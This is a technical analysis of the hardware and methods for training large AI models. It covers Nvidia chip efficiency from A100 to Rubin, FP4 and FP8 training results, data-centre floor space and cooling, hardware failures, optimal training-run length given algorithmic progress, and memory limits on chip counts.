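The number format makes the biggest difference on paper. In FP16, a Rubin site delivers a peak of 1.6 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with an estimated 0.33 trillion for GPT-4's A100s. That is a gain of 4.9 times in a little over six years, or about 1.3 times a year, which fits the trend well. If Rubin uses FP4 instead, the gain is about 43 times, or 1.8 times a year. Nvidia has put most of the added hardware into low-precision arithmetic. According to Nvidia, the transistor count and peak FP16 performance both rose 1.6 times from Blackwell to Rubin, while peak FP4 performance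 rose 3.5 times. Developers benefit from the additional FP4 performance only if training works at low precision.

Software accounts for much of the gain from one generation to the next. In the June 2026 tests at 256 chips, where both chips used recent software, the GB300 was only about 1.5 times as fast as the GB200. Nvidia claims a gain of about 3 times "in a single generation", rounding up the 2.7-times increase from 606 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s. The remaining factor of about 1.8 is mostly software that would have sped up the older chip too.

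Nvidia describes some of the changes that raised the GB300's speed from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion FLOP/s in three months. Engineers moved scheduling work from the ordinary processor onto the AI chip, so the chip no longer had to wait for instructions. Running communication between chips at the same time as calculation improved speed by 8%, and splitting the model's layers more evenly among groups of chips added another 4%. Most of these changes improved speed by only a few per cent each.

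Poor software can lose a developer far more than the gain from one hardware generation. On the same GB300s and the same model, Nvidia's engineers improved the performance of JAX, a widely used programming framework, nearly 10 times in six months, to 1,025 trillion FLOP/s per chip. It must have started at a little over 100 trillion, about what each A100 reportedly delivered during GPT-4's training in 2022. The improved software is available to everyone, but a team using the early version would have needed about ten times as many chips to match its speed.

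Rack-scale networking matters most for MoE models. Their experts are spread over many chips, so at every MoE layer the chips must send each token to the right experts and collect the results. Slow links leave the chips idle. Hopper servers connect eight chips through Nvidia's fastest links, while Blackwell and Rubin racks connect 72. With more chips connected this way, more of the traffic stays on the fast links and the chips run closer to their peak speed.

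The gain from newer hardware depends on the model being trained. Nvidia reported up to 1,960 trillion FLOP/s per GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B, more than three times the early DeepSeek-V3 figure for the same chip. Blackwell was 2.2 times as fast as Hopper in the Llama test, so an H100 probably delivered about 900 trillion FLOP/s there, far more than the 340 trillion in Huang's example. For its headline comparisons, Nvidia chose very large MoE models, on which older hardware does worst. The choice is defensible because most leading models are now MoE models, but a developer training a smaller or denser model can expect a gain nearer to the measured two or three times.

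| Comparison | Nvidia's headline | Measured at equal chip counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Blackwell | 4 times fewer chips | 2.2 times as fast at first, later 3.2 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| GB200 to GB300 | about 3 times the throughput | 1.4–1.65 times as fast (DeepSeek-V3) |
| GB200 to Rubin | 4 times fewer chips | 2.7 times as fast (DeepSeek-V3) |

### Floor space

The computer hall has shrunk much faster than the power it needs. Between Huang's two clusters, floor area fell by a factor of about 36 while power fell by a factor of less than 4, using the earlier planning figure of 3 square metres per rack, aisles included. The 8,000 Hopper chips fill 1,000 servers. Each server draws about 10 kW, which is all that a traditional air-cooled rack can handle, so the hall needs 1,000 racks and 3,000 square metres. The 2,000 Blackwell chips fit into 28 racks, or about 84 square metres.

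Air cannot carry heat away fast enough from a rack that draws 120 to 140 kW, so the Blackwell and Rubin racks use liquid cooling. They are also heavy, so a site needs a strong floor as well as cooling pipes. The GB200 rack weighs 3,000 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes), according to Nvidia's *GTC Wrap-Up* (2024).

The rest of the site shrinks only in proportion to its power. A 4 MW site needs transformers and switchgear for 4 MW, usually with backup batteries and generators, and equipment to release 4 MW of heat outdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that all this equipment takes 100 square metres per megawatt. It would take up 1,500 square metres at the Hopper site, a third of the total, and 400 at the Blackwell site, more than four-fifths of the total. The whole Blackwell site would be about a ninth the size of the Hopper site.

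Some of the cooling equipment can shrink too. Nvidia designed Rubin racks to accept coolant at 45°C, which is warmer than outdoor air almost anywhere. Operators can therefore usually cool the liquid with fans and radiators instead of chillers, the large refrigeration machines that many data centres use. This also saves electricity, but the site still needs outdoor cooling.

### How much further efficiency can go

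Some recent gains can't be repeated indefinitely. Number formats can shrink from 16 bits to 4, but not much further. Chip designers have also put less effort into arithmetic that AI doesn't need. Standard 64-bit speed has barely changed in three generations, with Nvidia rating Hopper at 34 trillion FLOP/s, Blackwell at 40 trillion and Rubin at 33 trillion. Once designers have shifted most of a chip to low-precision arithmetic, they will have to rely more on better transistors and ways of moving data.

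Physics sets a minimum on the energy computation uses, but hardware is still far above it. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A Rubin site uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each FP4 operation at peak speed, roughly 25 million times as much. Each operation involves hundreds of bit-level steps, so the real gap is smaller, perhaps a factor of 100,000.

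Ordinary chips will stop improving well before that point. A transistor needs far more energy than Landauer's minimum to switch reliably, and much of a chip's energy goes into charging the wires that carry data. That energy grows with the square of the voltage, which has fallen only slowly since the mid-2000s, so shrinking transistors saves less energy than it once did. The practical limit depends on how far engineers can lower the voltage and shorten the wires, which nobody knows precisely.

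The FP16 trend shows no clear sign of stopping yet. Repeating GPT-4's run on Rubin chips in FP16, with the same utilisation and duration, would take about 1,950 chips and 4.9 MW, compared with around 24 MW for the A100s. If the power needed keeps falling by a factor of 1.34 a year, another tenfold fall would take about eight years.

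## Training in 8-bit and 4-bit number formats

A Rubin chip's peak speed is almost nine times as high in FP4 as in FP16. If a developer could use all of that speed, repeating GPT-4's run would take about 220 Rubin chips instead of 1,950. Tests on Blackwell, the previous generation, suggest a much smaller gain. Blackwell's FP4 peak is four to six times its FP16 peak, but pretraining in FP4 has run only about 1.2 to 2 times as fast as 16-bit training. FP4 pretraining also makes the model slightly worse.

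### How a number fits into 4 bits

Computers store floating-point numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent of a power of two, and the rest hold the mantissa, the digits that the power of two multiplies. The number 6, for example, is +1.5 × 2². More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more mantissa bits put its values closer together.

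| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 |

BF16 is a 16-bit format with the range of FP32 but far fewer digits. Chips run it at the same peak speed as FP16, and most 16-bit training now uses it. The two FP8 formats divide their bits differently. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) explains that weights (a model's main parameters) and activations (the values that pass from layer to layer) need at least three mantissa bits. Gradients, which the training software uses to adjust each weight, vary more in size and can use the wider range of E5M2.

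Shorter numbers speed up arithmetic because the circuit that multiplies two mantissas grows roughly with the square of their length, so designers can fit more small multipliers into the same area and power. Each memory transfer also carries twice as many values when they are half as long. Halving the bits therefore roughly doubles peak speed, although designers can depart from this rule, as Nvidia did on the GB300 by making FP4 three times as fast as FP8.

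FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Rounding a weight of 0.31 directly gives 0.5, an error of about 60%. Chips reduce such errors by dividing each small block of values by a shared scaling factor, chosen so that the largest value in the block becomes 6. If the largest value is 0.9, the factor is 0.15. The weight becomes 0.31 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.07, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by 0.15 gives 0.30, an error of about 3%.

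Scaling works badly when one value in the block is much larger than the others. If the largest value were 9, the factor would be 1.5, and 0.31 would become 0.21 and round to zero. Smaller blocks help because fewer values share a factor with an outlier. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 values an 8-bit scaling factor and the whole array one FP32 factor. Including the block factors, it takes 4.5 bits per value. MXFP4, an industry-standard alternative, uses blocks of 32 values and allows only powers of two as factors.

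### How training tolerates the rounding

In a typical training step, a weight changes by far too little to alter its FP4 value. The software therefore keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32, adds the changes there, and makes a new FP4 copy for the next step. If each step adds 0.0001 to the weight of 0.31, the FP4 copy stays at 0.30 for about 650 steps, then jumps to 0.45, the next available value.

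FP4 speeds up the calculation but barely reduces the memory needed to hold a model during training. The usual training software stores an FP32 master copy of each weight, plus two more FP32 values used to decide how large each change to the weight should be. Together these take 12 bytes per parameter, whatever format the arithmetic uses.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's main description of the method, restricts FP4 to the large matrix multiplications in the model's linear layers. The chip reads FP4 inputs but adds up the results in FP32. Nvidia also uses four safeguards:

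- About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16. In Nvidia's tests, training broke down when every linear layer used FP4.
- Before calculating the changes to the weights, the software mixes each group of 16 values together, using an operation called a random Hadamard transform. This spreads an outlier across the group.
- Gradients go through stochastic rounding. With a factor of 0.15, a value of 0.02 would always round to zero. Stochastic rounding instead turns it into 0.075 about 27% of the time, so the average is still 0.02.
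- Weights share one factor across a 16 × 16 square, so that the forward and backward halves of a training step use the same rounded weights.

### What the experiments found

Nvidia, Arm and Intel published a common FP8 specification in September 2022. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a wide variety of image and language models trained in FP8 matched the accuracy of 16-bit training. DeepSeek later used FP8 for much of DeepSeek-V3's training.

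Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to predict how much using fewer bits degrades a model. They proposed that training in low precision reduces a model's effective number of parameters, so that it performs like a slightly smaller model trained in high precision. A developer could compensate by training a larger model in low precision, which they suggest may be the best use of a fixed compute budget. They also found that reducing a model's precision after training, to run it more cheaply, degrades it more the more data it was trained on, until additional training data makes the reduced-precision model worse. This second finding is not a prediction about models trained in FP4 from the start.

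In a 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. For most of the run, its loss stayed within 1% of that of an otherwise similar model trained in FP8, but the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% at the end. The two models' benchmark scores were close, with neither consistently ahead.

| Test | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.62 | 62.58 |
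| MATH | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The model scored lower on both coding tests. Nvidia suspects that the differences are noise, which is possible, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell.

In 2026 Nvidia used FP4 for much larger models. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the 2025 test used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an MoE model with 12.7 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, which took about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia calls the Ultra run the largest demonstration of stable, accurate NVFP4 training that it knows of. That run used about a third of GPT-4's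 training compute, so repeating GPT-4's run in FP4 would go somewhat beyond the published evidence.

To check the effect of FP4 on Ultra, Nvidia took saved copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% worse on average. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because each comparison model had already trained on trillions of tokens in FP4, and Nvidia did not train an Ultra entirely in BF16.

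Ultra's training also broke down twice. Around 8 trillion tokens, the loss shot up after engineers switched from FP32 to BF16 for adding up some gradients, to send less data between chips. Some of those gradients were too small to register in the sum with BF16's seven mantissa bits. Going back to FP32 fixed the problem. Nvidia never found the cause of the second breakdown, around 16 trillion tokens. Switching from FP4 to BF16 didn't prevent it, which suggests that FP4 was not the immediate cause, though FP4 could have done damage earlier in the run. Nvidia went back to an earlier copy of the model and ended training sooner than planned.

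By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's pretraining in FP4, 7% of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In a comparison on a smaller model, FP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 because it rounded very small gradients to zero. Nvidia also switched a copy of Super to 8-bit arithmetic late in training. The loss improved but the benchmark scores did not, so Nvidia kept the FP4 version.

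Short experiments can miss these problems. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several FP4 methods on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. When the 8-billion-parameter model used FP4 in every linear layer, it trained normally for 300 billion tokens before failing. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, the best method finished 1 trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% higher than with BF16 for the smaller model and less than 0.81% higher for the larger one. Most of the researchers work at Nvidia, which also ran the other large tests and sells the chips.

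### Peak and delivered gains

Several teams have measured how much faster FP4 makes training on Blackwell chips. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the speedup for a long pretraining run at Nvidia. *Quartet II* (2026) reports it for several hundred training steps with models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) compares Nvidia's standard software with custom code on an 8-billion-parameter model. *miniTE* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, a part of post-training.

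| Measurement | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|
| Fishman and colleagues | about 1.2 |
| *Quartet II* | 1.48–1.68, rising with model size |
| Hu, Nvidia's software | 1.47 |
| Hu, fastest custom code | 2.0 |
| *miniTE*, standard NVFP4 | about 0.95 |
| *miniTE*, faster code, backward pass in BF16 | about 1.37 |

The gains are much smaller than four because FP4 speeds up only part of the work. If a fraction f of the original time goes to multiplications that become s times as fast, then

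speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If FP4 makes the work it affects 4 times as fast (s = 4), an overall speed-up of 1.5 implies that this work took about 44% of the original time (f ≈ 0.44). A speed-up of 2 implies about 67%. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the speed-up from each halving of the bits, though it ignores the extra work of converting numbers to FP4.

| Step | Peak gain on GB200 | Delivered gain |
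|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits | 2 | 1.1–1.5 (estimated) |
| 8 to 4 bits | 2 | 1.1–1.3 (estimated) |
| 16 to 4 bits | 4 | 1.2–2.0 (measured, pretraining) |

Some of the untouched work is arithmetic that has to stay in higher precision, including the protected layers and the attention calculation, which relates each token to the others. Communication doesn't shrink much either. In Nvidia's 2025 method, chips combine their gradients in FP32 and exchange other results in BF16, so using FP4 doesn't reduce this network traffic. Ultra's failure at 8 trillion tokens shows the risk of reducing that traffic.

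Converting numbers to FP4 also takes time. In NVFP4, the chip has to find the largest value in an entire array before it can finish converting any of it, which can require an extra pass through memory. Hu's fastest code avoids this wait by using local factors and combining the conversion with the multiplication. The safeguards slow training too. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing the Hadamard transform and moving 16 protected linear layers to FP4 raised speed by 21% on one GB200.

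FP4 raises delivered throughput but lowers utilisation. Hu's BF16 run reached about 44% of the chip's BF16 peak. One of the custom FP4 versions was twice as fast but reached only about 22% of the FP4 peak. Applying the usual 30–40% utilisation to an FP4 peak would therefore underestimate the size of the site required.

Developers also have to weigh speed against quality. That custom version ended with a loss 2.11% worse than BF16, compared with 0.87% for a version that used Nvidia's software, kept the last four blocks of layers in BF16 and ran about 1.44 times as fast as BF16. Training on more tokens can recover the lost quality, but it offsets some of the speed-up. In Nvidia's 2025 tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap in loss relative to BF16 was about 1 percentage point larger for MXFP4 than for NVFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing Ultra's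 0.4% gap would take roughly 13% more tokens and reduce a speed-up of 1.5 times to about 1.3 times. This is a rough estimate because it extrapolates from one small model.

### Counting the gain once

Comparisons between chip generations often include the change in number format. Huang's figure of 2,000 Blackwell chips, for example, already depends on low precision, so dividing it by another 1.5 to account for FP4 would count the same improvement twice.

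Measured throughput raises the same issue. Nvidia's figure of 1,648 trillion FLOP/s for the GB300 comes without a number format, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is due to FP4. The estimate of 1,600 GB300s for GPT-4's run therefore already includes any gain from FP4, and adding one separately would count it twice. Blackwell's later gain of about 1.45 times on Llama 3.1 405B also combines the effects of FP4 and better software.

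The gain from 8-bit or 4-bit training can be applied to a starting figure that assumes 16-bit training. The estimate of 1,950 Rubin chips and 4.9 MW for GPT-4's run assumes FP16, so a delivered gain of 1.2 to 2 times would reduce it to about 1,000–1,600 chips and 2.4–4.1 MW. Rubin might do somewhat better because its FP4 peak is 8.75 times its FP16 peak, but the formula gives a gain of only about 2.4 times even if two-thirds of the original training time speeds up by that factor.

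Training compute doesn't include the gain from smaller number formats, because an FP4 multiplication counts as one FLOP, just like an FP16 one. Estimates of the yearly fall in training compute can therefore be combined with a format gain. Combining that gain with estimates of the fall in training cost would usually count it twice, because those estimates already include the savings from cheaper arithmetic.

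### What is left below 4 bits

Using fewer than 4 bits would add little further speed. If FP4 makes training 1.5 times as fast, the formula gives a limit of 1.8 even if the affected multiplications took no time. If FP4 doubles the speed, the limit is 3. A format with fewer bits could therefore add at most a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 on top of FP4, and in practice it would add less because its multiplications would still take some time. A 3-bit number would have only two bits left after the sign, enough for four magnitudes. Its scaling factors would also take up a larger share of the storage unless the blocks grew, and larger blocks would make outliers harder to handle.

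Hardware for training below 4 bits is also missing. Blackwell's fast arithmetic units support nothing shorter than 4 bits, and Nvidia describes Rubin's as optimised for NVFP4 and FP8. More of the remaining gain probably lies in moving work that still runs in 16 or 32 bits to shorter formats. Nvidia says it plans to use FP4 in all linear layers and extend it to attention and communication. That will be hard, because in its 2026 experiments training still failed unless some layers stayed in higher precision.

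## Running longer on fewer chips

Under the sizing identity, training with half as many chips takes twice as many days, so a developer can shrink a site without any new technology by training for longer. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, or about 1.3 million chip-days. The table spreads those hours over three schedules, with an assumed power of 1,590 W per H100.

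| H100s | Duration | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 80 days | 25 MW |
| 3,500 | 1 year | 5.6 MW |
| 1,760 | 2 years | 2.8 MW |

All three schedules use about 49 gigawatt-hours of electricity. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the project, describes one stage on 8,192 chips and others on 16,384, so Meta's own run probably took longer than the 80 days in the first row.

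The paper gives a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing it by the H100-hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the FP16 peak. Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion when training ran normally, so the published hours seem to include a good deal of lost time, and a smaller cluster would lose less.

### Failures and lost time

One faulty chip usually stops the whole run until engineers reload a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. During 54 days of Llama 3.1 405B's training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. The 419 unexpected ones occurred about once every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

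If all 16,384 chips were working throughout, that is one unexpected interruption per 51,000 chip-hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training with 504 chips, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes, which is almost the same rate per chip-hour. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of chips for any job that uses more than 32. Training Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have been interrupted unexpectedly around 600 times on any of the three schedules. With 1,760 chips, the interruptions would have been about 29 hours apart.

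Each interruption would have wasted much less computing time, because it would have idled 1,760 chips instead of 16,384. If a restart takes equally long on both clusters, 600 restarts take up about a ninth as much of a two-year run as of an 80-day run. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training, so it lost less than 10%. The smaller cluster would lose at most around 1%.

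Large operators have since got better at handling hardware failures, which reduces the advantage of using fewer chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips spent 95–97% of its time training. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that failures need not limit the size of a run if each chip's state is also kept in other chips' memory, so that recovery doesn't depend on slow storage. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that a breakdown every three hours lowers utilisation by 19%, even with a checkpoint every half hour. In another run, Meta had breakdowns about that often and lost roughly half as much, so the estimate looks high for a well-run cluster.

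A small cluster can also be unreliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's earlier model OPT-175B, trained on 992 A100s, needed more than 105 restarts, or one every 14 hours. That is one per 14,000 chip-hours, more than three times the rate for Llama 3.1 405B. Maintenance is another exception because it depends on elapsed time. At Meta's rate, a two-year run would have more than 600 planned stops, compared with about 70 in an 80-day run.

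Smaller clusters also get slightly more work out of each running chip. Meta's utilisation was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. Its network connected groups of 3,072 chips at full speed, but the links between groups had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every chip to communicate at full speed. A cluster of 1,760 chips would fit inside one group. Fewer stoppages and better utilisation together might raise the work done per chip-hour by 10–20%, so the two-year run might need about 1,500 to 1,600 chips instead of 1,760.

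### Checkpoints and wear

*SPARe* gives a formula for how often to save a checkpoint, where s is the time a save takes, f the time between failures and r the time needed to restart:

best interval = s + √(s² + 2s(f + r))

Suppose that saving a checkpoint takes one minute and restarting after a failure takes ten. The best interval between saves is then about 21 minutes if a failure occurs every three hours, and about an hour if one occurs every 29 hours.

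A long run needs checkpoints less often but depends on them more. A fault that damages the model without stopping the run may go unnoticed for weeks, so the developer needs old copies to go back to, as Nvidia did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. On Meta's 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. Losing every good copy 20 months into a two-year run would delay the model far longer than any failure in an 80-day run.

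Hardware failures also matter more in a smaller cluster. *FFTrainer* puts the typical time between failures at 80,000 to 100,000 hours per chip, which implies 310 to 390 failures over 30.84 million chip-hours, however long the run takes. That is about 2% of a 16,000-chip cluster but around a fifth of a 1,760-chip one. Many failed chips recover after a reset, but the operator of a small site would need a relatively large stock of spares, or a supplier still selling the same chip two years later.

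### When waiting beats starting

Algorithmic progress puts a limit on how long a run should last. Suppose a developer has a fixed set of chips that would need D years to train a model with today's methods. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed at a continuous rate g, so after t years the requirement is e^(−gt) times today's. A developer who waits t years before starting finishes at

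finish = t + D × e^(−gt)

Waiting one more day delays the start by a day and shortens the run by g × D × e^(−gt) days. The delay and the time saved are equal when the run, D × e^(−gt), takes 1/g years. If the run would take longer than that, the developer finishes sooner by waiting. Otherwise, starting at once is fastest.

If the requirement falls threefold each year, g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the longest sensible run is about 11 months. If it falls tenfold, g = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and the limit is about 5 months. Epoch AI's central estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold, so tenfold is a high case. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 3,900 H100s at the 11-month limit and about 8,100 at the 5-month limit, compared with the 16,000 Meta used. Running longer therefore cuts the cluster by a factor of two to four, less than the ninefold cut that the two-year schedule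 seems to offer.

A run slightly longer than the limit finishes only slightly later than it could have. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer facing a run that would take a year if started now would finish only about a day and a half sooner by waiting a month to start.

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) reached the same 1/g rule from a different starting point, a developer who must finish by a deadline and wants the most compute for the money. Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them, and the best compromise is a run of length 1/g. If other things also improve with time, their growth rates add to g and shorten the optimal run.

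| What improves with time | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same three, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

The last case dates from a revision in May 2026. Adding chips makes a longer run sensible because the developer can start without waiting for a bigger budget. The original estimate of algorithmic progress came from image recognition and was a 44-fold improvement over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. Assuming threefold algorithmic progress and a 1.35-fold gain in hardware cost-effectiveness each year, Epoch AI now puts the limit at 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The 11-month figure is longer because it assumes that the developer already has the chips and gains nothing from newer ones.

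### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that a run keeps the methods it started with, but developers do change them. During Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining, Meta raised the share of mathematics and non-English text, added recent web pages and cut back data it had found to be poor. A reader commenting on *The longest training run* objected more generally that a developer can resume a run from a checkpoint with a better learning method or better hardware.

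If a run could adopt every improvement as it appeared, with no loss of earlier progress, waiting would never help. The finish time would be ln(1 + gD) ÷ g, which is always earlier than the best result from waiting. For a run that would take two years with today's methods, the three strategies finish after the following number of months:

| Strategy | Threefold fall | Tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and change nothing | 24 | 24 |
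| Wait, then run for 1/g | 19.5 | 13 |
| Start now and adopt every improvement | 13 | 9 |

Real runs fall between the last two rows. A new data mix is easy to adopt during a run, but a new model design may not fit the parameters already trained. The most thorough attempt to make such changes is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes more than twenty "surgeries" in which OpenAI transferred the trained parameters into a changed model or game. One surgery moved the system to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it beat the world champions, which left too little time to retrain from scratch. But many other surgeries failed, and because of restarts and reversals, OpenAI completed only 180 days of training in ten months.

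The rule also assumes that hardware improves smoothly and that developers plan around it. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested this on 95 training runs. The chips were on average two and a half years old, and runs that started on better chips were no shorter. Researchers connected with the open-model group EleutherAI also said they did not plan this way. The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths. However, the model's upper limits on run length mostly held. The longest run, presumably OpenAI Five, lasted 180 days. In a reply, Epoch AI accepted that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the downsides of a late release, but defended a limit of about a year.

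Sevilla and colleagues attribute the limit on run length to competition, since a rival who starts later with better methods can overtake a very long run. A state programme or a secretive group with no rival might not mind being overtaken, but with a fixed set of chips it would still finish sooner and use less electricity by waiting for better methods. It might start early anyway if it feared losing its chips or could not get the improvements that others were making. If methods improve by only 1.5 times a year, the limit is about two and a half years, and a group with no access to new methods has no such limit.

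A group that does not mind when it finishes gains more by starting later than by running longer. If the number of H100s needed falls threefold each year, waiting two years would cut the requirement for an 11-month run from 3,900 to about 430, provided that so few chips can hold and train the model.

### How long frontier runs last

Frontier developers have been using longer runs to train bigger models. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 leading language models and found that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend, runs reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating the same trend gives about seven months for October 2026, but developers rarely publish how long their newest runs took. Well-documented runs such as GPT-4's and Llama 3.1 405B's lasted about three months.

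In a separate analysis of leading models since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth in training compute into three factors. Each factor's share of the growth follows from the logarithm of its growth rate.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

Utilisation may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out. For the largest AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

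Run length can't keep growing at this pace if the limit is real. According to Epoch AI's 2026 summary, frontier training compute has grown roughly 5 times a year since 2020, and the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow only about 3.6 times a year. To keep up the old pace, developers would have to add chips faster, and the largest sites would grow faster too.

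## Memory and interconnect as lower limits on chip count

Training for longer reduces the number of chips a developer needs, but the chips must still hold the whole model and pass results to each other quickly. Holding a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, requires at least 28 GB300s during training. Those 28 chips would take more than two years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, so a developer who wants to finish much sooner needs far more than 28.

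### What the chips have to hold

A chip normally calculates on data in its own fast memory. During training, that memory holds four kinds of data:

- the weights
- the optimiser state, which the training software uses to decide how far to change each weight
- the gradients
- the activations, which the chip calculates on the way forward through the model and needs again on the way back

The weights and the optimiser state together take 12 bytes per parameter. Adam, the most common optimiser, accounts for 8 of them, because it keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. This gives a simple memory floor:

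smallest number of chips = parameters × 12 bytes ÷ memory per chip

A model with 671 billion parameters needs about 8 terabytes (TB) of memory, and one with 1.8 trillion, the reported size of GPT-4, needs about 22 TB. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's chips. The V100 came before the A100, and the H200 is an H100 with more memory.

| Chip | Memory | Chips for 671 billion parameters | Chips for 1.8 trillion parameters |
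|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 32 GB | 252 | 675 |
| A100, H100 | 80 GB | 101 | 270 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 58 | 154 |
| GB200 | 186 GB | 44 | 117 |
| GB300, Rubin | 288 GB | 28 | 75 |

Memory per chip has grown more slowly than speed. A GB300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an A100 but 8 times its peak FP16 speed, and Rubin is faster still with no more memory than the GB300. The number of chips needed for memory therefore falls more slowly than the number needed for speed.

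Twelve bytes per parameter is close to the minimum for ordinary training. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16, because it includes a 16-bit working copy of each weight and a 16-bit gradient. At 16 bytes, the 671-billion-parameter model needs 38 GB300s instead of 28.

Activations also take up memory. The amount depends on how many tokens a chip processes at once, so developers can limit it by processing each batch in small pieces. They can also discard most activations and recalculate them later. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that this cuts the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from about 60 GB to 8 GB but requires 33% more calculation. With very long texts, activations can still take up most of the memory. In *SuperOffload*, Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser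 state, but 2 TB for activations when trained on million-token sequences.

Assuming, for planning, that activations and other temporary data take a quarter of each chip's memory, the 671-billion-parameter model needs about 50 GB300s and the 1.8-trillion-parameter model needs about 133.

These figures assume that the cluster stores the model only once. In the simplest form of parallel training, every chip keeps a full copy, which limited 32 GB chips to models of about 1.4 billion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to divide the weights, gradients and optimiser state among the chips, so that the cluster's total memory limits the size of the model. They calculated that 1,024 V100s could hold a trillion-parameter model, but training it would take more than a year.

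### Ways to lower the floor

Developers can shrink the optimiser state. *NOVAK* (2026) describes 8-bit optimisers, which store Adam's averages in a quarter of the usual space. That would reduce the total from 12 bytes per parameter to about 6 and halve the minimum chip count, to 14 GB300s for 671 billion parameters. Another optimiser, Adafactor, replaces a table of one average per weight with one number per row and one per column. For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, it stores 20,000 values instead of 100 million.

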